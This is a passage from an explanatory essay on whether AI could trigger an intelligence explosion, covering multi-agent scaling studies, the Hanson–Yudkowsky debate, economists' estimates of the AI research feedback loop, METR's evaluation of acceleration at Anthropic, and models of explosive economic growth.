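Good data on 100 agents could rule out the first curve, and probably the second. The last two are almost the same at 100 agents but differ threefold at a billion. The unit also doesn't show how much the first ten agents achieve, which might be a lot or very little. If the results are test scores, they cannot go above 100 per cent, so the curve has to flatten even if the group's ability keeps rising. The extrapolation is decent evidence that a billion copies of a current model would be far less than a billion times as useful, but it isn't an estimate of what they could do. Naam says that he has less data than he would like and that the returns may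 change.

Toby Ord gets a more favourable result from a different measure. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that Ord compares a group of agents with a single agent that works for longer, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Using ten times as many agents had the same effect as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.5 to 0.7. A group of four needed twice as many tokens in total as one agent, but could finish in half the time because the four worked in parallel.

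Ord had hoped for a lower value, because this one is high enough to make an explosion somewhat more likely. His result and Naam's can both be true. Ten agents may do as well as one agent that thinks four times as much, even if thinking four times as much adds only a few points to a test score. The growth equation depends on how the amount of useful research changes, which neither measure captures directly.

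Letting agents communicate helps in some cases. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave groups of agents a shared folder and no assigned roles. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well systems handle unfamiliar problems, a team of communicating agents did as well as about four times as many agents working separately. The advantage increased with the size of the team. Four agents also wrote a 1,957-byte program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4 per cent accuracy. The best human entry was 2,461 bytes, and the best program by a single agent was 3,160.

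The advantage of teams over separate agents is consistent with logarithmic returns. If each tenfold increase in the number of separate agents improves results by the same amount, a team that performs as well as four times as many separate agents has a fixed lead, and its results improve at the same rate as it grows. If the advantage increases with team size, results improve faster, but Park and colleagues tested at most 33 agents on ARC-AGI-3, and the largest team solved only about 8 per cent of the tasks. They also found that separate agents could do better when computing power was scarce or progress was hard to measure, and both conditions are common in AI research.

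Groups can also reason badly. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which four agents had to reach a joint decision. The evidence they all held pointed to the wrong answer, and only one or a few of them held the facts that pointed to the right one. Most model families chose correctly in 17 to 36 per cent of runs, although a single agent with all the evidence nearly always did. But Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 per cent, so the problem may not last.

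There is good reason to expect AI agents to get better at working together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that many earlier groups relied on elaborate written instructions. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. Naam replies that this is a count of the agents OpenAI ran, and that we would also need to know what the additional agents contributed.

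He doubts above all that large groups will produce new concepts. A study reported in Times Higher Education (*Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*) gives him some support. Over 12 weeks, 936 agents published 936 studies, mostly about AI. Their work scored higher than human papers for rigour and clarity, but only 20 per cent of their studies introduced a new concept, method or type of problem, compared with 89 per cent of the human papers. Left to themselves, the agents tended to study small models and minor variations on existing tests. That kind of work can still make AI more efficient, but the lack of novelty would be a serious limit if further progress depends on ideas as new as the ones behind today's models.

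### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had a version of this argument in 2008, on a blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought that one project might suddenly get far ahead of all the others. *Foom & Doom 1* describes the typical scenario as a small team with very little computing power building an unimpressive system that then improves itself to superintelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months.

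Hanson replied that most progress comes instead from a great many small innovations, which people all over the world make and then copy or sell. He argued that any single insight is worth little compared with the total, so a team that cuts itself off from other people's innovations loses more than it can discover alone. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose laboratory built computer tools partly to help itself build better tools. The tools were excellent and other people adopted them, but they did not lead to runaway improvement at the laboratory.

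Yudkowsky answered that human brains had kept the same basic design throughout the history Hanson was describing. Engelbart could improve his tools but not the mind using them. An AI that rewrites its own code also improves its ability to make further improvements, so Yudkowsky thought the economic record was a poor guide to its progress. He compared the change to the first nuclear reactor, where the reaction died out as long as each neutron released fewer than one further neutron on average. Adding one more layer of uranium raised that average to 1.0006, and the reaction then grew by itself.

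The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction explains well how a small change can have a sudden effect, and the return to research has a similar threshold at 1. But Enrico Fermi had measured how the reaction was changing and could calculate when it would become self-sustaining, whereas nobody has a comparable measurement for AI.

In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, with no human games, and within days it was better than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence for his side, since a simple design had overtaken a huge store of human knowledge. Hanson was less impressed, because Go is one narrow task.

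Later developments partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Building a leading model takes enormous numbers of chips and a large part of the world's written knowledge, and several companies have remained close competitors. This fits Hanson's view much better than the idea of a small team with one computer. But a single general method now produces systems that write code, prove theorems and translate, which fits Yudkowsky's belief in general intelligence better than Hanson's emphasis on many separate innovations.

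In 2026, Hanson returned to the question of how many separate abilities intelligence contains. He imagines a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics and tries to sell mathematical advice to the world. Its people might be capable, but the country would not get rich, because the world needs only so much mathematics and the skill does not carry over to enough other work. He suspects AI companies are in a similar position. Their systems have improved fastest at mathematics and coding, and he sees much less progress in most other jobs.

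The dispute is about why some people are more intelligent than others. If smarter people have a few powerful methods for learning anything, an AI that found better ones would soon be good at everything. Hanson thinks it more likely that they mostly have better brain hardware, which lets them apply the same large collection of inherited methods as everyone else, but faster and more reliably. If he is right, an AI would have to build up that collection field by field. Even after an explosion in mathematics and coding, he would expect the gains to take decades to spread through the economy.

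Yudkowsky answers that human intelligence is already a counterexample. Natural selection shaped our brains for hunting, making tools and dealing with one another, and the same brains later designed rockets without evolving further for the purpose. This is strong evidence that some abilities carry over very widely, but weaker evidence that they do so quickly, since billions of people took thousands of years to accumulate the knowledge that a rocket requires.

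Hanson's argument also mostly doesn't address the feedback loop. AI research consists mostly of mathematics, coding and experiments on computers, so AI could become far better at improving AI without learning to do most other jobs. Such a system might still be dangerous, and Hanson does not want policy to depend on his estimate. He would require AI companies to carry insurance for very large accidents, of around $100 billion per event. If insurers judged the risk to be high, they would charge high premiums, which would slow the companies down.

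## What measurements of AI research show

Most estimates of how much chips and AI agents contribute to research have come from outside the AI companies. In 2026, economists combined such estimates to calculate the strength of the whole feedback loop, and METR examined the loop from inside Anthropic. AI already seems to be speeding up AI research a lot, but it is much less clear that progress would keep speeding up without more staff and chips.

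### Where the 15 per cent threshold comes from

Cunningham and colleagues reduce the loop to three steps. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research effort leads to better algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, and the product of the three is the strength of the loop. If the product is above 1, an improvement in algorithms eventually leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates on its own.

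Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests. Models trained with 1 per cent more computing power score about 0.065 points higher, and they assume that a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. On their scale, that is an elasticity of 6.5. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year, so they estimate the return to research at 1.

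They had almost no evidence on how much a more capable model adds to research effort, so they calculated how much it would have to add for the loop to reach the threshold strength of 1. The other two elasticities multiply to 6.5, so the missing one must be 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

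If algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, the next model scores 0.065 points higher. At the threshold, that increase adds 1 per cent to research effort, which eventually makes algorithms another 1 per cent more efficient.

To see how close AI companies are to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. When the older model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 8.7 per cent per point, compounded continuously, which the economists round to 9. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold gain.

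### How far to trust the 9 per cent

The staff estimated the fourfold gain themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also measures only how fast people work, and research depends on chips too. The estimate comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for a different model. The first two problems suggest that the true figure is below 9 per cent.

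However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 17 per cent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold is also uncertain because estimates of how quickly algorithms improve vary widely. The next table shows the threshold for each of four published estimates, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

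| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (main training stage, largest models) | 0.8 | 18 per cent |
| 3-fold (main training stage) | 1.0 | 15 per cent |
| 3.5-fold (whole process) | 1.1 | 13 per cent |
| 10-fold (whole process, a 2026 estimate) | 2.1 | 7 per cent |

If the tenfold estimate is right, 9 per cent is already enough to meet the threshold. But research effort may also be growing more than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

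Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI for research. They suggest estimating the missing elasticity another way, by multiplying the value that an extra ECI point adds to AI labour by that labour's share of the research budget. Older studies imply that a point makes a given amount of AI labour about 15 to 30 per cent more valuable. At the top of that range, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold; at the bottom, essentially all of it. The range is rough because these studies used different tasks and earlier models, but a feedback loop above the threshold looks unlikely while most of the money still goes on staff and experiments.

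The economists also ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and what share of technical advances AI produced. One of their cheaper proposals is to ask research managers how much faster their work would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### What staff and companies report

The fourfold figure is the median answer of 130 Anthropic employees in March 2026, according to The Decoder. Anthropic also reported that its developers were producing eight times as much code as before they had coding agents. The company called the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and thought the true effect of Mythos Preview was somewhat below fourfold.

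Code volume may still be some evidence of productivity. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa argued that an eightfold rise in code plausibly means that each researcher gets more than twice as much done. He added that this could be wrong if AI writes more than twice as much code as a person for the same result, if the extra code is worth only 5 to 20 per cent as much as ordinary code, or if researchers are writing some of it for fun.

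Kwa guessed that research as a whole would move twice as fast once each researcher was about 3.5 times as productive. If labour has a weight of only one third, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, each researcher would have to be eight times as productive to get the same speedup.

There is good reason to discount what people say about their own speed, since METR has found that such estimates can be quite unreliable. In METR's early trials, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a later study that METR (2026) described in February, programmers from the original group took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 per cent less, but both ranges of uncertainty include no effect. The true gain could be much larger, because the programmers and tasks that benefit most from AI were often missing from the experiment.

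In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing the survey's sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it, and this objection looks stronger now than it did in May.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

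METR avoided the problem of self-reports by looking mainly at how quickly the models were improving. It had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. The data included test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces the main findings. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. METR's overall judgement is that the company now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not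 be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

The choice of starting date can change such a figure a lot. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, by forecastingaifutures, compares two calculations Anthropic made in the spring. Progress had sped up 1.86-fold if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it began with the next model, Opus 4.6. The second figure depended heavily on one very good model, Mythos Preview. METR could use several later models, including three unreleased ones that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* But the public models alone could still fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, as thezvi points out.

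METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration comes from the use of AI. If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR considers this number very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

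If training compute kept growing at the same rate, the other sources of progress must have sped up by much more than 1.9-fold. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. Together with a threefold gain in algorithms, that should add about 17 ECI points a year, close to the 15.5 that Anthropic used to gain on its own index, which is slightly different. For the total to grow 1.9 times as fast, algorithms and data would have to contribute about three times as much as before, equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 30-fold a year instead of threefold.

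This figure is startling enough to be a reason for caution about the index. METR's researchers also initially thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, given diminishing returns and the importance of computing power, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening. They may have overestimated the acceleration if Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, since later progress would then look fast by comparison.

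The index also mainly covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and good scores on such tasks can exaggerate how useful a model is. METR's *Notes* page summarises a test in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic checks. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the index had sometimes understated real-world gains.

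The staff's own estimates were far higher. In informal polls on Slack, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. By Kwa's rule of thumb, a twelvefold gain per researcher would make research overall about four times as fast, which is twice METR's estimate. So either the staff overestimate their gains or a shortage of computing power slows their research more than Kwa guessed.

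METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This is the most direct evidence so far on Whitfill and Wu's concern about a shortage of chips for experiments. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed data, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming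 weeks", including where the company stands relative to its safety policy.

Anthropic could not change METR's conclusions, and METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though it does accept free use of the models. That makes the report more credible than a company's own claims. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that this public account understated the acceleration. The 1.9 figure now has reasonable support, at least for tasks that are easy to check, but the 80 per cent figure is a judgement that readers mostly have to take on trust.

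### Why one doubling is not a runaway

METR's result and the calculation that the loop is below its threshold can both be right, because a loop too weak to sustain itself still amplifies growth that comes from outside. If the loop's strength is 0.5, a 1 per cent improvement from extra staff or chips leads to a further 0.5 per cent, then 0.25 per cent, and so on, for a total of 2 per cent. As long as staff and chips keep growing at their old rates, AI ends up improving twice as fast as it would without its own help, and then stays at that speed.

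The next table repeats the same calculation for other strengths. Speed means ECI points per year, compared with a world in which AI contributes nothing to AI research.

| Strength of the loop | Eventual speed if staff and chips grow as before | If staff and chips stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | progress slows |
| 0.5 | 2 | progress slows |
| 0.56 (9 per cent per point) | 2.3 | progress slows |
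| 0.75 | 4 | progress slows |
| 0.9 | 10 | progress slows |
| Above 1 | keeps rising | progress keeps speeding up |

If the speed of research has settled, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to loop strengths of about 0.2 to 0.7, all below the threshold of 1. The economists' generous estimate of 9 per cent per point would predict slightly more acceleration than METR found. But if the speed is still rising, the loop strength could be above 1, because a company with such a loop would also pass through a doubling before reaching higher speeds.

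Suppose a company used to gain 15 ECI points a year and now gains 30. If its speed doubled only once, every further 30 points will take 12 months. If its speed instead doubles with every 30 points gained, the next 30 points will take just under 9 months, the following 30 a little over 4, and the 30 after those about 2. Without some new limit, its score would reach infinity after 17 months.

These futures are very different but would be hard to tell apart at first. Over the first 9 months, the accelerating company would gain an average of about 42 points a year instead of 30. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate, with an old rate of 15, runs from about 22 to 42 points a year. So another 9 months of equally noisy data might not show which future is happening.

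In September, Naam gave a much more sceptical estimate, that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he measures strength in roughly the same way, the loop's strength is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and it should eventually make progress only 11 to 25 per cent faster. That is hard to reconcile with METR's findings. Naam wrote before METR's report and had no access to Anthropic's data, and part of his case was that OpenAI's models had stopped improving on a test of real research tasks. METR seems to have better evidence of how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic, but Naam may still be right that the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

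A doubling could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of building a model much more than others, which could produce what they call "growth spurts". The parts that AI did not improve would then slow the rest, as Thorstad argued. Other parts may be close to their limit. If software already uses half of the chips' capacity, for example, it can improve only twofold. The economists expect the biggest gains first where checking results takes few resources, as in running existing models more efficiently, and they expect slower gains in designing new models.

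Better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips, which speed up progress even if the research loop itself is weak. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total, since its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. The acceleration could therefore end once Anthropic makes up most of the total.

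The clearest test would be a period when staff and chips grew more slowly. If AI progress kept speeding up anyway, the loop would probably be above its threshold. If progress slowed along with the supply of chips, that would suggest a weaker loop. Such a period may come unplanned, since local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

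A company could also run an experiment without waiting, by randomly assigning its newest model to some research teams and the previous one to others, then comparing how much they achieve. Repeating this with each new model would show whether the gain per ECI point is rising from 9 per cent towards 15. It would also help to know which parts of the training process AI is improving, because gains confined to a few easily checked parts would point to a spurt.

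### Research without human direction

For now, AI speeds up research at Anthropic mostly by assisting people. Staff told METR that contributions by AI working entirely alone were less important, though METR saw signs that such contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, and people still supervised the work.

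Models do best where the goal is clear. Cunningham and colleagues cite company tests in which models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but often failed at complicated debugging. Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic compared Claude models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

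Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could manage a whole project. They gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended much the same way. Two cases are very few, and stronger models have come out since, but the test fits what Anthropic's staff told METR and suggests that engineering was no longer the main obstacle, at least until the summer.

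Some forecasters expect quick progress on the remaining obstacles. Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the first, which seems optimistic given the result of Kirgis and colleagues.

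A September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers is more cautious about dates. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, they conclude that some tentative extrapolations point to AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. In May, Clark had given a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without people by the end of 2028.

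Even that would not guarantee an intelligence explosion. But the forecasts made before this year now look low. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20 per cent chance that the combined growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency would triple in speed by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, at least one company has already achieved a good part of that speedup.

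## From better AI to economic growth

Faster progress at an AI company does not automatically make the rest of the economy grow faster. Hospitals, building sites and courts depend partly on work that AI cannot do, and this work can limit what they produce, much as a shortage of chips for experiments may limit AI research. Economists who doubt that AI will bring explosive growth mostly rely on some version of this argument.

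### Baumol's effect

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol pointed out that spending tends to shift towards whatever is hard to automate. A string quartet needs as many players as it did in Beethoven's time, while making a shirt takes far less work than it did then. Shirts have therefore become cheap compared with concerts. If people don't buy enough extra shirts to make up for the lower price, shirts' share of total spending falls, and further improvements in shirt-making add less to economic growth.

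Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They treated production as a large number of tasks, which machines gradually take over. The effect on total output again depends on the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks.

Suppose that this elasticity is 0.5 and that AI can do tasks that make up 60 per cent of the economy. Let *X* be the output of those tasks and *Z* the output of the tasks that still need people, with both starting at 1. Total output is then

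*Y = 1 / (0.6/X + 0.4/Z)*

If AI produces ten times as much and people produce the same as before, total output rises 2.17-fold. If AI produces a hundred times as much, it rises 2.46-fold. If AI's output becomes free and unlimited, 0.6/*X* falls to zero and total output is 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5 times its original level. Most of the gain therefore comes from the first tenfold increase in AI's output, which also cuts the automated tasks' share of spending from 60 to 13 per cent.

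A 2.5-fold rise would still equal about 46 years of growth at 2 per cent, but it would happen only once. The rise would be larger if the people whose work AI took over moved to the remaining tasks. If they all moved and were as productive as the people already doing those tasks, *Z* would also rise to 2.5 and total output to 6.25.

The next table shows the ceiling for other cases, assuming that nobody moves.

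| Share of the economy that AI does for free | Elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 60 per cent | 1.4 | 2.5 | 39 |
| 90 per cent | 2.2 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 99 per cent | 4.6 | 100 | 100 million |

If software made up 2 per cent of the economy, an infinite amount of it would make people only 1 to 8 per cent richer. But this limit rises steeply as the elasticity approaches 1, and there is no limit at 1 or above. Even someone confident that AI will soon do 90 per cent of all work would need to know the elasticity to say whether that will double output or multiply it by thousands.

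### Automating the last tasks

A richer economy can build more machines, but it does not automatically produce more people, so today there are soon too few people to work with the extra machines. Once machines can do every task, including making more machines, the supply of people no longer limits output. If every $100 of machines then produced $60 of goods a year and their owners spent half of that on more machines, the economy would grow by 30 per cent a year without new inventions.

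Automating research adds a second source of growth. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* explains Aghion, Jones and Jones's results with an imaginary civilisation that measures its progress in steps. Each step gives it ten times as much energy as the one before and takes twice as much inventing. If people do all the inventing and their number doubles every century, the civilisation climbs one step per century.

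Now suppose that robots do all the inventing and that the civilisation can build ten times as many of them after each step. Research effort rises tenfold while the difficulty only doubles, so each step takes a fifth as long as the one before. If one step takes a century, the next three take 20 years, 4 years and less than a year.

Partial automation, by contrast, raises the pace but doesn't make it keep accelerating. Suppose that every task is essential and that robots take over 2.3 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. People move from the automated tasks to the others, so with population growth of 0.7 per cent, the number of people on each remaining task grows by 3 per cent a year. It doubles in about 23 years, which is how long each step takes. This is more than four times as fast as without robots, but the pace is the same whether robots do 1 per cent or 99 per cent of the work.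 The acceleration begins only when they do all of it.

In this model, growth depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks, and hardly at all on how many they have already taken over. Clancy thinks this fits the computer age, when researchers handed one task after another to machines while overall growth stayed steady or slowed.

Many of the last tasks to be automated are likely to be physical. In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, Körding and Marinescu divide the economy into work that people can do by processing information alone and work that requires bodies, equipment and presence. They argue that the two complement each other, so more intelligence brings smaller and smaller gains when physical capacity grows slowly. Large manufacturing projects in their example take an average of 25.6 months to build, and new medicines still need trials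 on people.

One reader replied that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design robots, and robot factories, that would quickly remove the physical limits. This is a good objection to treating physical capacity as fixed, but it is less convincing about speed, because people or existing machines would have to build the first such factories at something like today's pace.

### Nordhaus's tests

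If AI were about to cause explosive growth, ordinary economic statistics should show early signs of it. William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, proposed a set of tests for these signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). He defined an economic singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year. The tests below come from that 2017 draft, and the final article appeared in a journal in 2021.

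Nordhaus observes that "the economy does not run on bits alone". People need physical goods such as food, and production needs labour, energy and materials as well as information. If information can easily replace these other inputs, companies will rely increasingly on it because it is improving fastest, and growth will accelerate. Otherwise, even huge improvements in computing will eventually make no difference to growth.

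He first looked for Baumol's effect in what Americans buy. In data on 89 kinds of consumer spending from 1929 to 2012, goods whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, as Baumol would have expected. But the effect slowed the growth of consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Telephones, internet services and similar goods were an exception, because their share of spending rose as their prices fell.

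Nordhaus then turned to production, where a true singularity could occur if machines can easily replace workers. In his simulation, the number of workers is constant, machines improve by 10 per cent a year, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1.25. Growth remains moderate for decades, then exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years. The table shows what he looked for in American data and what he found.

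| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (an elasticity above 1) | Roughly 1, with too much uncertainty to say more | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1 per cent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Owners of capital receive a rising share of income | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
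| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell slowly after 1960 | Negative |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Rising, mainly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Productivity is surging in other industries because statistics miss improvements in IT | No broad surge | Negative |

The dates are the weakest part of Nordhaus's analysis. He estimated them by extending past trends until capital's share reached 80 per cent, the level at which growth took off in his simulation. He called this kind of exercise primitive. It would also miss the acceleration he was looking for, because the trends should speed up as a singularity approaches. His data end several years before modern language models appeared.

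The productivity test is more useful because a change should show up in the growth rate long before it shows up in the total, as with world population and the 1960 doomsday formula.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now keeps a tracker based on Nordhaus's six indicators. *Tracking the economic singularity* applies fixed rules to decide whether each indicator shows signs of a takeoff and how strong those signs are. Using several indicators makes one unusual series less likely to decide the result. The lab cautions that even if all six pointed to a takeoff, this would not prove that explosive growth was coming. For instance, higher house prices could raise capital's share of income without any contribution from AI.

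### Weak links in past growth

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have tried to measure how much automation has contributed to growth so far. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they call essential tasks "weak links" because the scarcest of them limits total output.

In Jones and Tonetti's account, a company gives a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch saves almost nothing at first. The gain comes later because the machine improves faster than people do. In the industries they studied, machines' productivity at a given task rose at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. At that rate, a machine that matched a worker in 1950 would have been almost nine times as productive as a worker by 2023.

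Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if American businesses had kept improving their machines but had not automated any new tasks after 1950. About 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity, which is output relative to combined labour and capital, would have disappeared. The tasks that machines did not do would soon have limited the gains from better machines. This is reasonable support for the idea of weak links, but the exact figure is shaky because Jones and Tonetti worked out which tasks had been automated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which they describe as a "heroic measurement".

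They use the same model to project growth, with automation in both production and research. New ideas lead to more automation, which leads to more ideas, so growth accelerates for at least 50 years. If automation continues as it has in American business as a whole, growth still reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060.

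Jones and Tonetti's paper is marked as preliminary, and its dates deserve little weight. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites figures from an earlier draft in which output was 4 per cent higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, the economy grows by 13 per cent a year in 2040. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), thinks automation will come sooner than they assume and so expects growth of at least 30 per cent. Even 13 per cent would be several times America's usual growth rate, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to about what rapid automation could do.

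Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI, since people have to automate nearly all of them before growth takes off, but could make the risks arrive sooner. An AI that can do only one thing extremely well, such as hacking, cannot transform the economy, but it could do great harm by breaking one link that everything else depends on.

The best-known sceptical estimate is Daron Acemoglu's 2024 calculation of AI's effect on American productivity over the following ten years. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that he found about 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year, or roughly 0.7 per cent over the decade. He thought most of the tasks AI could affect were low in value, too hard for AI to do reliably yet, or both. Aghion and Simon Bunel, also in 2024, questioned some of his choices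 and got a figure ten times as high.

Both estimates were reasonable attempts to value the AI of 2024, but they are now mainly of historical interest because they start from the tasks that AI could do at the time. Acemoglu was not valuing models that can write most of an AI company's code.

### Models with explosive growth

Other economists get explosive growth from models that resemble Jones and Tonetti's in many ways. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments and put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50 per cent if people develop AI that can broadly replace human labour. They accepted that regulation, physical limits or problems in controlling AI could prevent such growth. In Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), explosive growth is also possible once AI automates the production of both goods and ideas.

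The most detailed recent argument is in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a 2026 working paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. It describes several feedback loops that strengthen one another. Extra output pays for more chips, which run more AI workers. Some of those workers produce goods, some write better AI software and some design better chips, and all of this raises output again.

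An example with invented numbers shows why the links between the loops matter. Suppose 1 per cent more output pays for machines and AI workers that raise production by 0.4 per cent, better software that adds 0.3 per cent, and better chips that add 0.4 per cent. Each loop would fade on its own, but together they raise output by 1.1 per cent, so growth accelerates. The software loop inside AI companies could therefore be too weak to sustain itself, as Cunningham and colleagues' estimate suggests, and still contribute to explosive growth in the economy.

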